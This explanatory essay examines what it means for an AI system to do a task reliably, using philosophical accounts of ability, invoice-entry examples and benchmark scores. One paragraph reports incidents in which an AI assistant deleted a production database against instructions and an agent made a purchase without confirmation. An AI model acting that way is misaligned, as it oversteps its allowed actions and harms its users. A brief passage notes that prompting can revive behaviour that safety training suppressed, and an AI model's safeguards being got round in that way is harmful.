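# Reliable capability in AI systems as a rate of success, and how to choose the situations that count

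## What it means to say that an AI system can do something reliably

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the things it can do, such as translating a contract, writing a working program or reading the total off an invoice. People learn about them mostly through tests, in which an evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, often a standard set called a benchmark, and counts how many it completes. Someone then turns the count into a simple claim that the system can or can't do something.

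Whether an AI system can do something is hard to answer until the person asking says how often it has to work and in what circumstances. A pocket calculator returns the same answer to the same sum every time, but a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, may answer the same question differently on different runs. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly by chance. Small changes to the question can also affect the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when someone adds irrelevant information. An AI agent, a model equipped with tools such as a web browser so that it can pursue a goal over many steps, has more places to go wrong. According to the same report, even a simple pop-up ad can derail a whole task.

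Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, such as what it takes for someone to be able to hit a home run when even good batters usually fail. One family of answers looks at how often the person succeeds across the occasions when they try. This idea applies fairly well to AI systems, though we have to be careful about what "trying" and "occasions" could mean for a machine.

### Three readings of "can"

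Suppose a company announces that its agent can enter invoice totals in a ledger. The company may mean that the agent has done it at least once. It may mean that the agent could do it with the right instructions, tools and computing time. Or it may mean that a bookkeeper can rely on the agent to enter the right total nearly every time. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

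A single success proves very little, and philosophers writing about machine learning have imagined a model called UNIFORM to show why. Like a language model, UNIFORM takes in text and outputs text, but it ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. It could therefore produce any sequence of tokens by chance, including any correct answer that a language model has ever given to the same question.

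Suppose the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and the correct invoice total takes four of them. The chance that UNIFORM produces that total on a given run is (1/50,000)⁴, or about 1 in 6.25 × 10¹⁸. At a billion runs a second, the first correct total would take about 200 years on average. But the first run could happen to produce it, and an observer would then have recorded one correct total from a system with no bookkeeping ability. The output doesn't depend on the invoice, so UNIFORM would have been just as likely to produce the same number for a different one.

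An agent that gets one total right in a sales demonstration might be a good bookkeeper or might have got lucky on an easy page, and the demonstration can't settle which. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects the reasoning of language models, draws this distinction by sorting tasks according to the probability that the model solves them. It uses two cut-offs. The lower one, ε, is close to zero and stands for statistical impossibility. The higher one, δ, marks reliable solvability and excludes what the paper calls "lucky guesses". The model solves tasks between the two on some runs and fails on others. One success is usually decent evidence that a task lies above ε, but it leaves almost entirely open whether the task lies above δ.

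One failure is about as uninformative as one success. The model may have made a chance error on that run, the task may have been ambiguously worded, or the scoring software may have marked a correct answer wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to improve training data, gives these reasons for treating a failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. It defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over a group of test items with similar conditions.

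A system that fails at a task could still do it under other conditions, because the way people run a model changes what it does. Worked examples in the instructions can turn failure into success, and so can a calculator or more computing power while the model works on its answer. A failed test under one setup therefore doesn't show that the model would fail under another. Bengio and colleagues argue that because performance depends so heavily on the particular test items and instructions, it is difficult to prove, with high confidence, that a system can't do something dangerous. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

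For a danger of that size, it makes sense to ask what the system could do under some conditions, since a single success in the wrong hands might do unacceptable harm. That question doesn't suit the bookkeeper, because the conditions that make the agent work may be expensive or unknown to anyone in her office. She could also make almost any agent "succeed" by typing the correct total into its instructions, but she would already need to know the total.

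When she asks whether she can count on the agent, she is asking how often it would get the total right on the invoices she is likely to give it. She can count on it even if it sometimes fails, just as a competent human bookkeeper sometimes mistypes a figure. A new agent may also deserve her trust before it has entered any invoices. The proportional account is an attempt to make this idea of reliability exact.

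### Who relies on such claims

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations considering a system use them to find out whether it can automate particular tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) takes this division from earlier work on evaluation. It adds that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions, so a loose claim about capability can have legal weight.

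In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, unreliability was the concern about AI that people raised most often. The category included both false statements and the work of checking for them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites that study alongside some well-known failures. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. According to the paper, internal assessments had judged all of these systems capable. These few incidents don't show how common such failures are, but they illustrate how a system can pass its tests and still fail its users, a possibility that saying "it can do it" tends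 to obscure.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities and reliability in its glossary, but neither definition includes a number. The report is about as official a source as the field has. It grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform "and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". This is better than saying only that a system "can" do something, because it includes the degree of competence and the conditions. The glossary defines reliability separately, as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed.

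The body of the paper says that agents can now "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, based on a success rate of about 80%. If 50% is good enough, the tasks can be just over two hours long. These figures date from early 2026 and newer agents have surpassed them, but they show that the paper uses "reliably" for a system that fails one time in five. Readers who had seen only the glossary would probably have expected a higher rate, and the paper itself acknowledges that 80% likely falls short of what many professional settings would require before letting an agent work alone. An 80% threshold is fine for tracking progress from year to year, but an agent that meets it should not necessarily be trusted with work such as keeping accounts.

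### The proportional account

An AI system can reliably do something if it succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it aims to do it. Philosophers call the general form of this idea the success view, and a related account, the conditional analysis of model abilities, was written specifically for machine learning. Several ordinary words in this definition need precise meanings.

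A situation is one possible occasion for doing the task, including anything about it that might affect the result. For the invoice agent, a situation is a particular invoice, with its layout, smudges and oddly placed tax line. Possible occasions include next month's invoices and invoices that could have arrived but never will.

An attempt is a situation in which the system aims at the outcome. In other situations, the system may refuse the task, pass it to a person, or do something else, such as summarising an invoice when its job was to enter the total.

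The success condition is the rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Reasonable people can choose different rules for the same piece of work. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which an agent wrote code that functioned, but people still had to do significant work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The agent succeeded if the rule is that the code runs, but failed if the rule is that the project can use the code as it stands.

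Background conditions are the setup in which someone runs the model: the instructions in its prompt, the sampling settings that control how random its output is, the tools it can call, the software around it, and the time or computing power it is allowed. Carro and colleagues call this the operational context and also include the means of access, because a model may behave differently through a chat interface than when a programmer calls it directly. The line between the situation and the background conditions is partly a convention. Roughly, the situation is what changes from case to case, such as the invoice, while the operator keeps background conditions such as the prompt and the tools fixed.

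The threshold is the success rate from which the system counts as having the capability.

The one-sentence account leaves evaluators to decide what counts as aiming at the outcome, what counts as success, which situations are relevant, and what rate is enough. The criteria for aiming and relevance determine which situations are counted. The success condition determines how many of those are successes, and the threshold determines how large that fraction must be. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about an agent's behaviour can still disagree about whether it has the capability if they make any one of these choices differently.

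On the proportional account, calling a system reliable at a task means only that its success rate is high enough. Some researchers use the word more broadly. Rabanser and colleagues use it for several properties, including giving the same result on repeated runs and keeping the harm small when something goes wrong. They contrast reliability with capability and say that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits. The proportional account doesn't contradict their findings, but the two uses of the word are easy to confuse.

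### An agent that enters invoices

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to enter the total from each of 1,000 invoices in its ledger. The invoices are printed, scanned or handwritten. The agent attempts all the printed and scanned ones but hands some of the handwritten ones to a person without entering anything. Success means that the total in the ledger matches the total on the invoice.

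| Kind of invoice | Received | Handed to a person | Attempted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Printed | 700 | 0 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Scanned | 200 | 0 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Handwritten | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The agent has entered handwritten totals correctly thirty times. It could quite possibly do better on them under other conditions, such as with a sharper image or a better prompt, but the table doesn't include results for those conditions. Whether the company can rely on the agent to enter these totals correctly is harder to say, even with every count available.

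The 40 invoices that the agent handed over are not failed attempts if it never aimed to enter them, and a cautious accountant may be glad that it left them alone. But the manager who bought the agent to save labour still has to pay someone to enter them. The success condition could also be different. The rule above counts an entry with the right total under the wrong supplier as a success, but the supplier who doesn't get paid would count it as a failure.

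The right mix of invoices also depends on the company. Seven hundred printed invoices out of a thousand may be typical for this one but far too many for a builder whose suppliers write their bills by hand. How many errors are acceptable depends on whether a person checks each entry before any money moves or the payments go out overnight unchecked. The company mostly wants to know how the system will handle future invoices, and the results on these thousand are only evidence of that.

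## Ability as a proportion of successes

According to the success view, which the philosopher Romy Jaster sets out in *Agents' Abilities* (2020), an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

Jaster defines a situation as a possible world (a complete way things could have gone) over some stretch of time. She counts situations rather than whole worlds because a person may intend the same thing many times in one world, and each occasion matters. Which situations are relevant depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Someone asking about a gymnast's handstand will usually hold her strength and training fixed and let her mood and the floor vary. Jaster takes an intention to be a state that normally sets off the action straight away. She uses intentions rather than desires because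 a person who wants to go dancing but wants to sleep even more will stay in bed, and that night shouldn't count against her ability to dance.

As a ratio, the account looks like this:

v = P / I

I is the size of the set of relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do the thing, and P is the size of the part of that set in which she does it. Jaster calls the ratio v = P/I the modal success rate, where philosophers use "modal" for anything to do with what is possible. The agent has the ability if v is high enough.

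One of her examples is whether a darts player can hit the bull's eye. Suppose the player throws in 1,000 relevant situations, all counting equally. In 800 of them she intends to hit the bull's eye, and in 560 of those she hits it. In the other 200 she aims at a different part of the board, and six of those darts land in the bull's eye by accident. Her modal success rate is 560/800, or 70%. The six accidental hits are in neither number because she didn't intend them. If her pub team requires 60%, it would say that she can hit the bull's eye, while a coach who requires 90% would say that she can't.

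Her track record is the share of throws she has actually landed, and Jaster treats it only as evidence about her modal success rate. Jaster takes the term "track record" from the epistemologist John Greco, who pointed out that luck can produce a good or a poor record. If our player throws 20 darts at the bull's eye in an evening, and each has an independent 70% chance, she will land 17 or more on about one evening in nine. Anyone who saw only that evening would estimate her rate at 85% or higher. In the ledger example, the agent got 855 of its 960 attempts right, a track record of 89%. Its modal success rate would have been the same if the company had never sent it an invoice.

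### What the proportion repairs

The success view is meant to replace two older accounts of ability. One is the simple conditional analysis, which goes back to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). On this analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose (or tried, or intended) to. It appealed to philosophers who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, because even if the past and the laws of nature settled that you would stay at home last night, it may still be true that you would have gone out if you had chosen to.

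Philosophers normally judge a "would" statement like this by imagining the smallest change to the actual world that makes the "if" part true, and then checking whether the rest is true as well. This gives the wrong answer for a gymnast on a rocking boat. She keeps her ability to do a handstand when she steps aboard, but the analysis implies that she can't do one, because in the closest case in which she tries, she is still on the boat and falls over.

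The analysis also has trouble with degrees of ability. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, Fred and Ted. Fred's algorithm gets 99% of weather patterns right, and Ted's gets 55% right. On a day when both algorithms give the correct forecast, each man would succeed if he tried, so the analysis counts them as equally able. Its defenders could grade the quality of each performance, so that one driver would drive at level 10 and another at level 1. But grading doesn't separate Fred from Ted, because Fred's forecast for today is no better than Ted's. Fred is the better forecaster because he would also be right on many days when Ted would be wrong, and the analysis leaves out those days.

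In other cases it is too generous. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses a person so afraid of spiders that she can't bring herself to try to touch one. It is true that she would touch one if she tried, because she would only try if she had lost the fear, yet she can't touch spiders. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer made this kind of objection in the 1960s, and according to *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023), most philosophers considered the analysis dead by the early 1970s. Mandelkern and colleagues tried to revive it in 2017, but Kittle argues that Lehrer's objection also defeats their version.

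The rival account, which Jaster calls possibilism, grew out of work in logic and linguistics on the word "can". On this view, a person can do something if it is possible for her to do it given certain facts, and the relevant facts vary with the conversation. Possibilism handles the spider case well. If we hold her fear fixed, there is no possible situation in which she touches a spider. If we hold only her arms and eyesight fixed, there are many, which explains why someone might insist that she is physically able to do it.

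But for a possibilist, one success among the relevant situations is enough, so a darts player who misses 99 times in 100 can hit the bull's eye, and Ted can forecast the weather just as Fred can. A possibilist might rank the situations by how normal they are and compare the most normal ones in which each man succeeds. Jaster replies that both men would get the forecast right in the most normal world imaginable, since each is right more often than not. More generally, any such ranking compares one man's best case with the other's, but we wanted to know how many good cases each has.

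She also adopts a logical argument from Anthony Kenny. Possibility obeys two basic laws: whatever actually happens is possible, and if it is possible that one or other of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible by itself. Ability seems to break both. A beginner who hits the bull's eye by a fluke hasn't shown that she can hit it. For the second law, suppose another player hits the board 96% of the time when she aims at it, and so hits either the upper or the lower half that often, but hits a particular half only 55% of the time when she aims at that half. If ability requires a 90% success rate, she can hit one half or the other, but she can't hit the upper half and she can't hit the lower half. This would be a contradiction if "can" meant "possibly", but not if it refers to a success rate, because a throw can be accurate enough for the whole board without being accurate enough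 for half of it.

Jaster regards Kenny's argument as conclusive, but it depends on a threshold well above zero. She allows that in some conversations one hit in a hundred is enough to make "she can hit it" true, and there "can" works much as the possibilists say.

The success view combines the conditional analysis's link between intention and performance with possibilism's restriction to situations that share certain facts. It uses a proportion of situations, whereas the conditional analysis uses the closest case and possibilism uses any case at all. The gymnast keeps her ability because she is on firm ground in most of the relevant situations. Fred's success rate is 0.99 and Ted's is 0.55. If we hold fixed the fear of the person with the phobia, there are no situations in which she intends to touch a spider. I is then zero, and since we can't divide by zero, she has no success rate that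 could be high enough.

### The debt to work on dispositions

Jaster says that the idea of a proportion owes much to David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who were writing about dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. Philosophers had tried to analyse these with single "would" statements too. On this view, a glass is fragile if it would break if someone struck it. The standard objection is that a fragile glass could be packed so well that it wouldn't break. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman argued that even versions designed to avoid this objection face five more problems. One is that they can't account properly for comparisons, such as one glass being more fragile than another.

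They propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the right stimulus occurs, with the laws of nature and the object's internal make-up held fixed. The packed glass is fragile because it would break in a large share of these cases, most of which involve no packaging. A more fragile glass would break in more of them. Speakers can set the required share differently, so a chemist may refuse to call something fragile when other people would.

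On a direct extension of this to abilities, an agent can do something if she would do it in a suitable proportion of cases. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa has proposed something close to that. Jaster thinks it is nearly right but would drop the "would". Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the "would" statements in the proposal have to be maximally specific, with each "if" clause describing a complete case. If we hold fixed the fear of the person with the phobia, every relevant "if" clause describes an impossible case, in which she has the phobia and intends to touch a spider. On the standard theory, a "would" statement with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. 100% of the statements about her are therefore true, which would make her extremely good at touching spiders. Counting situations instead of "would" statements avoids this result, because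 there are no possible situations in which she has the phobia and intends to touch a spider.

This is a fairly small repair, and a philosopher who rejects the rule about impossible "if" clauses has less reason to adopt it. The two proposals are alike in most other respects, and Jaster calls defenders of the "would" version her allies.

### Degrees and weights

The success view easily explains degrees of ability. Other things being equal, the higher the modal success rate, the greater the ability. Speakers then apply a cut-off that suits the occasion, just as they set a higher cut-off for calling a basketball player "tall" than for a two-year-old. Someone who has driven only twice can drive if the task is to move a car across an empty car park, but not if it is to cross a crowded city.

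For some abilities, though, a count of successes misses what people care about. Imagine two pianists who both get through a piece every time they sit down to play it, one beautifully and the other badly. Each has a success rate of 100%, but nobody would call them equally good. Jaster therefore distinguishes reliability, which is how often the agent performs at all, from achievement, which is how well she performs. She gives each situation a value between 0, for a performance too miserable to count, and 1, for an ideal one. She then combines the two dimensions in a formula:

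SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the share of the relevant intention situations in which the agent performs. A is the average value across all those situations, counting 0 when she doesn't perform. The multipliers m and n reflect how much reliability and achievement matter to whoever is asking. In the following invented example, Anna gets through the piece more often, but Clara plays it better.

| Pianist | Situations in which she performs | Value of each performance | R | A | SR if m = 0.5, n = 0.5 | SR if m = 0.2, n = 0.8 |
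|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 9 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Clara | 6 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Anna is the better pianist if the two dimensions matter equally, and Clara is better if achievement matters four times as much. A restaurant that needs music every night and a record company that can keep the best take could reasonably choose different multipliers.

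The formula has two flaws. Because a missed performance scores 0 in the average, A already includes reliability: it equals R multiplied by the average value of the performances that do take place. Reliability therefore still affects the score when m is set to zero, which is supposed to leave only achievement. A flawless pianist who manages to play half the time would then score 0.5, the same as a mediocre one who always plays at a value of 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with Jaster's remark that people usually prefer the pianist with the better performance, even if she can give it in far fewer circumstances. The result also isn't really a proportion unless m and n add up to 1. With both set to 1, Anna would score 1.26.

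This would probably not trouble Jaster. She calls the formula a toy model and mentions other ways to score achievement, such as by a pianist's best performance or by the worst performance of an emergency doctor, whose job is to prevent harm. Using the best performance would fix the problem with the flawless pianist. Jaster asks readers to accept only the general idea that an ability corresponds to a weighted proportion. That seems reasonable for a philosophical account, but anyone publishing such scores would have to settle the details and report R and A separately so that readers could tell what a score meant.

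### When there are infinitely many situations

The ratio P/I is easy to calculate when there are 800 situations, but in reality there may be infinitely many. Jaster raises the problem herself, with her own ability to jump as the example. If she holds only her muscles fixed, the length of every hair on her head can still vary continuously. That gives infinitely many situations in which she intends to jump and infinitely many in which she does. If "size" means the number of members, P and I are both infinite for good and bad jumpers, and the ratio can't distinguish between them.

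She replies in part that Greco, Sosa and most other recent writers on abilities and dispositions have the same problem, because they also rely on proportions of worlds or situations. This is true but doesn't solve the problem. Her more useful suggestion is to use measure theory, the mathematics of sizes such as length, area and probability. If we match each number with its double, the points between 0 and 1 on a ruler pair off exactly with the points between 0 and 2. The two stretches therefore have equally many points, but the second is twice as long. Similarly, one set of situations could take up a larger region than another even if both are infinite.

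To measure the size of a region of possible situations, we need distances between the situations. John Bigelow proposed in 1976 that similarity between worlds could supply these distances, and Jaster adopts the idea. The modal success rate is then the size of the region in which the agent intends and succeeds, divided by the size of the region in which she intends. Jaster admits that finding a suitable similarity measure is difficult and would take another book. She says she would work with probabilities instead if proportions of worlds turned out to make no sense.

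For practical purposes, the fallback may be the better option. A probability measure, usually written μ, gives each set of situations a number from 0 to 1, so that the whole collection gets 1 and the numbers for sets that don't overlap add up. If P and I now stand for the sets themselves, the modal success rate becomes μ(P)/μ(I), which is the probability that the agent succeeds given that she intends to. This works for infinite sets as long as μ(I) is above zero. It can also handle chance, because an evaluator can treat two runs of a language model on the same invoice as different situations, each weighted by how likely it is. If the evaluator draws test situations independently at random according to μ, the track record tends towards the modal success rate as the test gets longer.

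Mathematics doesn't determine which measure to choose, and the choice can change the success rate. Suppose an agent reads an invoice correctly whenever the scan has a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch, and always fails below that. The relevant scans range from 100 to 500 dots per inch, and one evaluator spreads the probability evenly over that range. The agent succeeds from 200 to 500, which is 300 of the 400 units, so its rate is 75%.

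Another evaluator spreads the probability evenly over the number of dots on the page, which grows with the square of the resolution, so a scan at 200 dots per inch has four times as many dots as one at 100. The rate is now (500² − 200²)/(500² − 100²) = 210,000/240,000 = 87.5%. The evaluators agree about the agent, the scans and what counts as a correct reading. But if the threshold is 80%, this evaluator has to say that the agent can read these invoices, and the other has to say that it can't.

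Choosing situations by their similarity requires a measure of similarity, since two scans could count as similar because their resolutions are close or because their numbers of dots are close. The person who makes the claim has to choose the measure and justify it by the claim's purpose. A company can look at its own post. If nine scans in ten arrive at 300 dots per inch and the rest at 150, the rate that matters to it is 90%. A philosopher asking whether somebody can jump has no such figures, and for many everyday abilities the modal success rate is probably much less exact than the formula suggests.

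### Rare successes and missing intentions

Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, his world record, but he almost always failed when he tried. Vetter and Jaster use this case against the theory that an ability is a disposition to do what one tries to do, because a disposition has to show itself fairly reliably. They also mention artists who produce something truly innovative once or twice in a lifetime, and Kenny's example of pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. Kenny thought a single performance might be enough to establish that ability. These cases are awkward for any account that requires a high success rate, though Vetter and Jaster weren't arguing against the success view.

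The success view doesn't require a high rate in every context, so it can count Bolt as able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds despite his low rate of success. A speaker who cares about world records can set the threshold very low. She could also count only situations in which Bolt is in peak form on a fast track, which would raise his rate. But if we may lower the threshold whenever we already feel that somebody has an ability, the account follows our judgements and can't correct them. It can still explain what two people disagree about when one says that Bolt could run that time and the other says that he couldn't count on it. Bolt's case is also a much weaker objection to an account of reliable capability, since nobody would claim that he could reliably run that time.

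The word "intends" is also open to objection. Kittle argues that an analysis of "can" which mentions a mental state such as intending brings in a whole theory of action. If some actions happen without intention, each is a potential counterexample to the analysis. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, gives everyday examples, such as absent-mindedly scratching your nose or making the small movements that keep a bicycle upright. Both are criticising other accounts, but the basic success view has the word in the same place.

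Kittle thinks "tries" carries fewer assumptions than "intends", though it still carries some. Jaster rejects "tries" because many philosophers regard trying as an action. An account of the ability to act would then have to cover the ability to try. It would have to say that a person can try if she tries in enough of the situations in which she tries to try, which leads to an infinite regress. Jaster instead keeps "intends" for ordinary actions and allows other triggers for abilities that people exercise without intending to, which also matters for machines.

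### The ability to intend

Jaster ends the book with a question that she leaves unanswered. Some people with a fear of spiders can never form the intention to touch one. Others have a milder phobia and occasionally form the intention in therapy, and then they do touch the spider. Suppose that a mild phobic forms the intention in five therapy sessions out of 100 and touches the spider each time. Both I and P are 5, so her modal success rate is 100%. A person with no fear, who forms the intention and touches the spider in all 100 sessions, has the same rate but is surely better at touching spiders.

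The two differ in how well they can form the intention. Jaster wants to treat this as a further ability with its own success rate, which is the share of relevant situations containing something that should prompt the intention in which the agent forms it. Intending isn't an action, so she doesn't need an intention to intend, which would start a regress. She is inclined to say that the prompt is an overriding reason to form the intention, but she leaves open whether this means a reason that actually motivates the agent or one that ought to.

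The agent in the ledger example raises a similar difficulty. It attempted 60 of the 100 handwritten invoices and entered 30 totals correctly, a track record of 50%. If it had attempted only the ten most legible ones and got nine right, its track record on handwritten invoices would have been 90%, but the ledger would have had 21 fewer correct entries.

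## An account written for machine learning models

Jaster's success view counts only situations in which the agent intends to do the thing, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), replace the requirement of intention with one about what best explains the model's output. On their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across the task's queries that if the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, the model succeeds.

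A query is one instance of the task, such as a particular invoice for the invoice agent. The prompt turns the query into an input the model can process. Harding and Sharadin call a directed output a case of "trying", though they add that their account doesn't depend on the word. Roughly, an output is directed at adding two numbers if it would change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

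### Three requirements

The argument for this definition starts with a very bad test of whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. We hand him one vase and conclude that he has the ability if and only if he identifies it correctly.

Kevin might have guessed, so we should try him on a range of vases. This is the requirement of reliability. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. How reliable it has to be depends on the ability. With hate speech, we may be concerned if the model produces it in even one situation.

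Kevin might also get many vases wrong because the room was dark or someone distracted him. An account should therefore separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a given occasion. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Models often face similar obstacles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, which hasn't been trained as a chat assistant and can't answer a psychological test in the required format. It may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

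*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that it is hard to defend strong claims that underlying abilities really exist in language models. It favors an approach from 1950s psychology, in which a concept like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a network of theory and observation. Harding and Sharadin describe Kevin's competence as something in his head, but their definition mentions only outputs, conditions, success and a best explanation. A reader who doubts that models contain capabilities could therefore probably accept most of it.

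Harding and Sharadin take reliability and competence together to give the working idea among machine learning practitioners, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. They think this is too generous. Kevin may have memorised these vases along with their labels, or he may be picking out the most battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries. A user might tell a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. The requirement of non-coincidence is that an account should explain why such successes aren't evidence of the ability and provide a way to spot them. The "if" clause in the definition is meant to meet this requirement. Spotting them can be difficult. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which takes up Harding and Sharadin's point about competence and performance,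 notes that a shortcut can keep working in many different environments.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps. For the invoice agent it would go like this:

1. Decide what counts as entering a total correctly, and collect many invoices.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
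3. Run the model on every invoice and record its output.
4. Discard the outputs that aren't directed at entering the total, using a test chosen in advance.
5. Work out how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the model is reliable under at least one set of conditions, it can do the task. If it is reliable under none, it can't.

Step 4 would remove the 40 handwritten invoices that the agent passed to a person. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as this step removes more outputs. They are also wary of any claim about a model that attempts only a narrow range of queries.

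The "can't" in step 5 is stronger than the definition supports, because the definition covers every possible set of background conditions, but an evaluator can test only some of them.

Counting attempts separately from successes helps explain what safety training does. Suppose a model attempts all of 100 harmful requests and succeeds at 80. After safety training, it attempts five and succeeds at four. Its success rate among attempts is still 80%, so the training has reduced how often it attempts the requests without changing its ability. Harding and Sharadin think this is roughly what happens when developers train models on people's preferences between outputs, since the right prompt can often bring the harmful behaviour back.

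If training ensured that no prompt could get the model to attempt such a request, the model could be a counterexample to the analysis. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the old objection about the person who can't bring herself to touch a spider. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' repair, which requires that some action that would normally lead to success be practically available. For a language model, an action would be more available if the texts that carry it out were more probable. Kittle's objection to the repair would need an answer before anyone relied on it for models. The success view avoids the problem, as it does in the spider case.

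### Where the model ends

To say what a model can do under different conditions, we first have to separate the model from the conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Together these make up a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the function needs other software to split the incoming text into tokens and use the scores to pick each next token. Commercial products often add hidden instructions, content filters and tools.

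All of that counts as background, because evaluators vary it. In general, a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation of the model. Harding and Sharadin count even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, as background, although developers train a model with one particular tokenizer. They cite work in which changing the tokenization significantly improved scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. They make an exception for very complex surrounding software, such as a program that chains together many calls to a model, which they would treat as creating a new model. Further training also creates a new model, because it changes the parameters.

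Whether a capability claim is true can depend on what we count as part of the system. Suppose a product includes a filter that blocks all the hate speech its model writes. The model can produce hate speech, but the product can't. Carro and colleagues adopt the same division, and identify a system by features such as its architecture, its version and whether it has had further training.

Harding and Sharadin say the choice of boundary is largely a convention, and that we should judge it by how well it serves evaluation. This seems right, but it means two people can use the same model name for different things. A developer may mean the parameters, while a customer may mean whatever system responds to her prompts.

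### Best conditions and average conditions

The conditional analysis and the success view both look at how often attempts succeed, but they treat background conditions differently. Let r(B) be the success rate among attempts under a set of conditions B, and let t be the threshold. On the conditional analysis, the model can do the task if r(B) is at least t for some B. The success view takes a single proportion over all the relevant situations. If those situations include several sets of conditions, the result is a weighted average:

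v = w₁r(B₁) + w₂r(B₂) + …

Each weight w is the share of all attempts made under those conditions. In Jaster's terms, Harding and Sharadin are possibilists about background conditions, since they require only one good set of conditions, but they require reliable success across the queries.

Suppose an agent enters invoice totals correctly on 95% of its attempts under one of ten prompts and on 55% under each of the other nine. Its best rate is 95%, and its average rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 55% = 59% if each prompt produces the same number of attempts. If the threshold for capability is 90%, the conditional analysis implies that the agent can enter invoice totals, while the success view applied to all ten prompts implies that it can't.

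The 95% is the success rate a developer can get from the agent once someone has found the good prompt. It is also the figure to worry about when the task is dangerous, because a malicious user can keep trying prompts until one works. The 59% is the share of entries a company should expect to be right if its staff write their own prompts and hit on each of the ten equally often. But a member of staff who always uses the same prompt will get either 95% or 55%.

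If the company builds the good prompt into the software, every relevant situation includes that prompt, and the success view also gives 95%. The two accounts therefore differ only when the relevant conditions vary or nobody has specified them. Anyone who quotes 95% as a rate users can rely on should be able to explain how users will get that prompt.

The average also depends on how often the agent makes an attempt. Suppose it receives 200 invoices under each prompt. It attempts all 200 under the good prompt and gets 190 right, but attempts only 100 under each of the other nine and gets 55 right. The average is now (190 + 9 × 55)/(200 + 9 × 100) = 685/1,100, or 62%. The agent is no better under any prompt than before, but its average rose because it skipped more invoices under the prompts where it was weak.

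Some machine learning researchers define a capability by average performance. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small changes of wording. With a baseline of 70%, our agent wouldn't qualify. But the paper also calls a capability latent if prompting or adjustments inside the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. "Latent" reasonably describes an agent that needs the right one of ten prompts, and it is more informative than "can" or "can't".

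### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A recent test produced a gap about as large as the one in the invented case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model plays through a harness, the software around it that controls, among other things, how much of its earlier work it can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the games, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness.

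The score measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. The same question about conditions applies, even though the score isn't strictly a success rate. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

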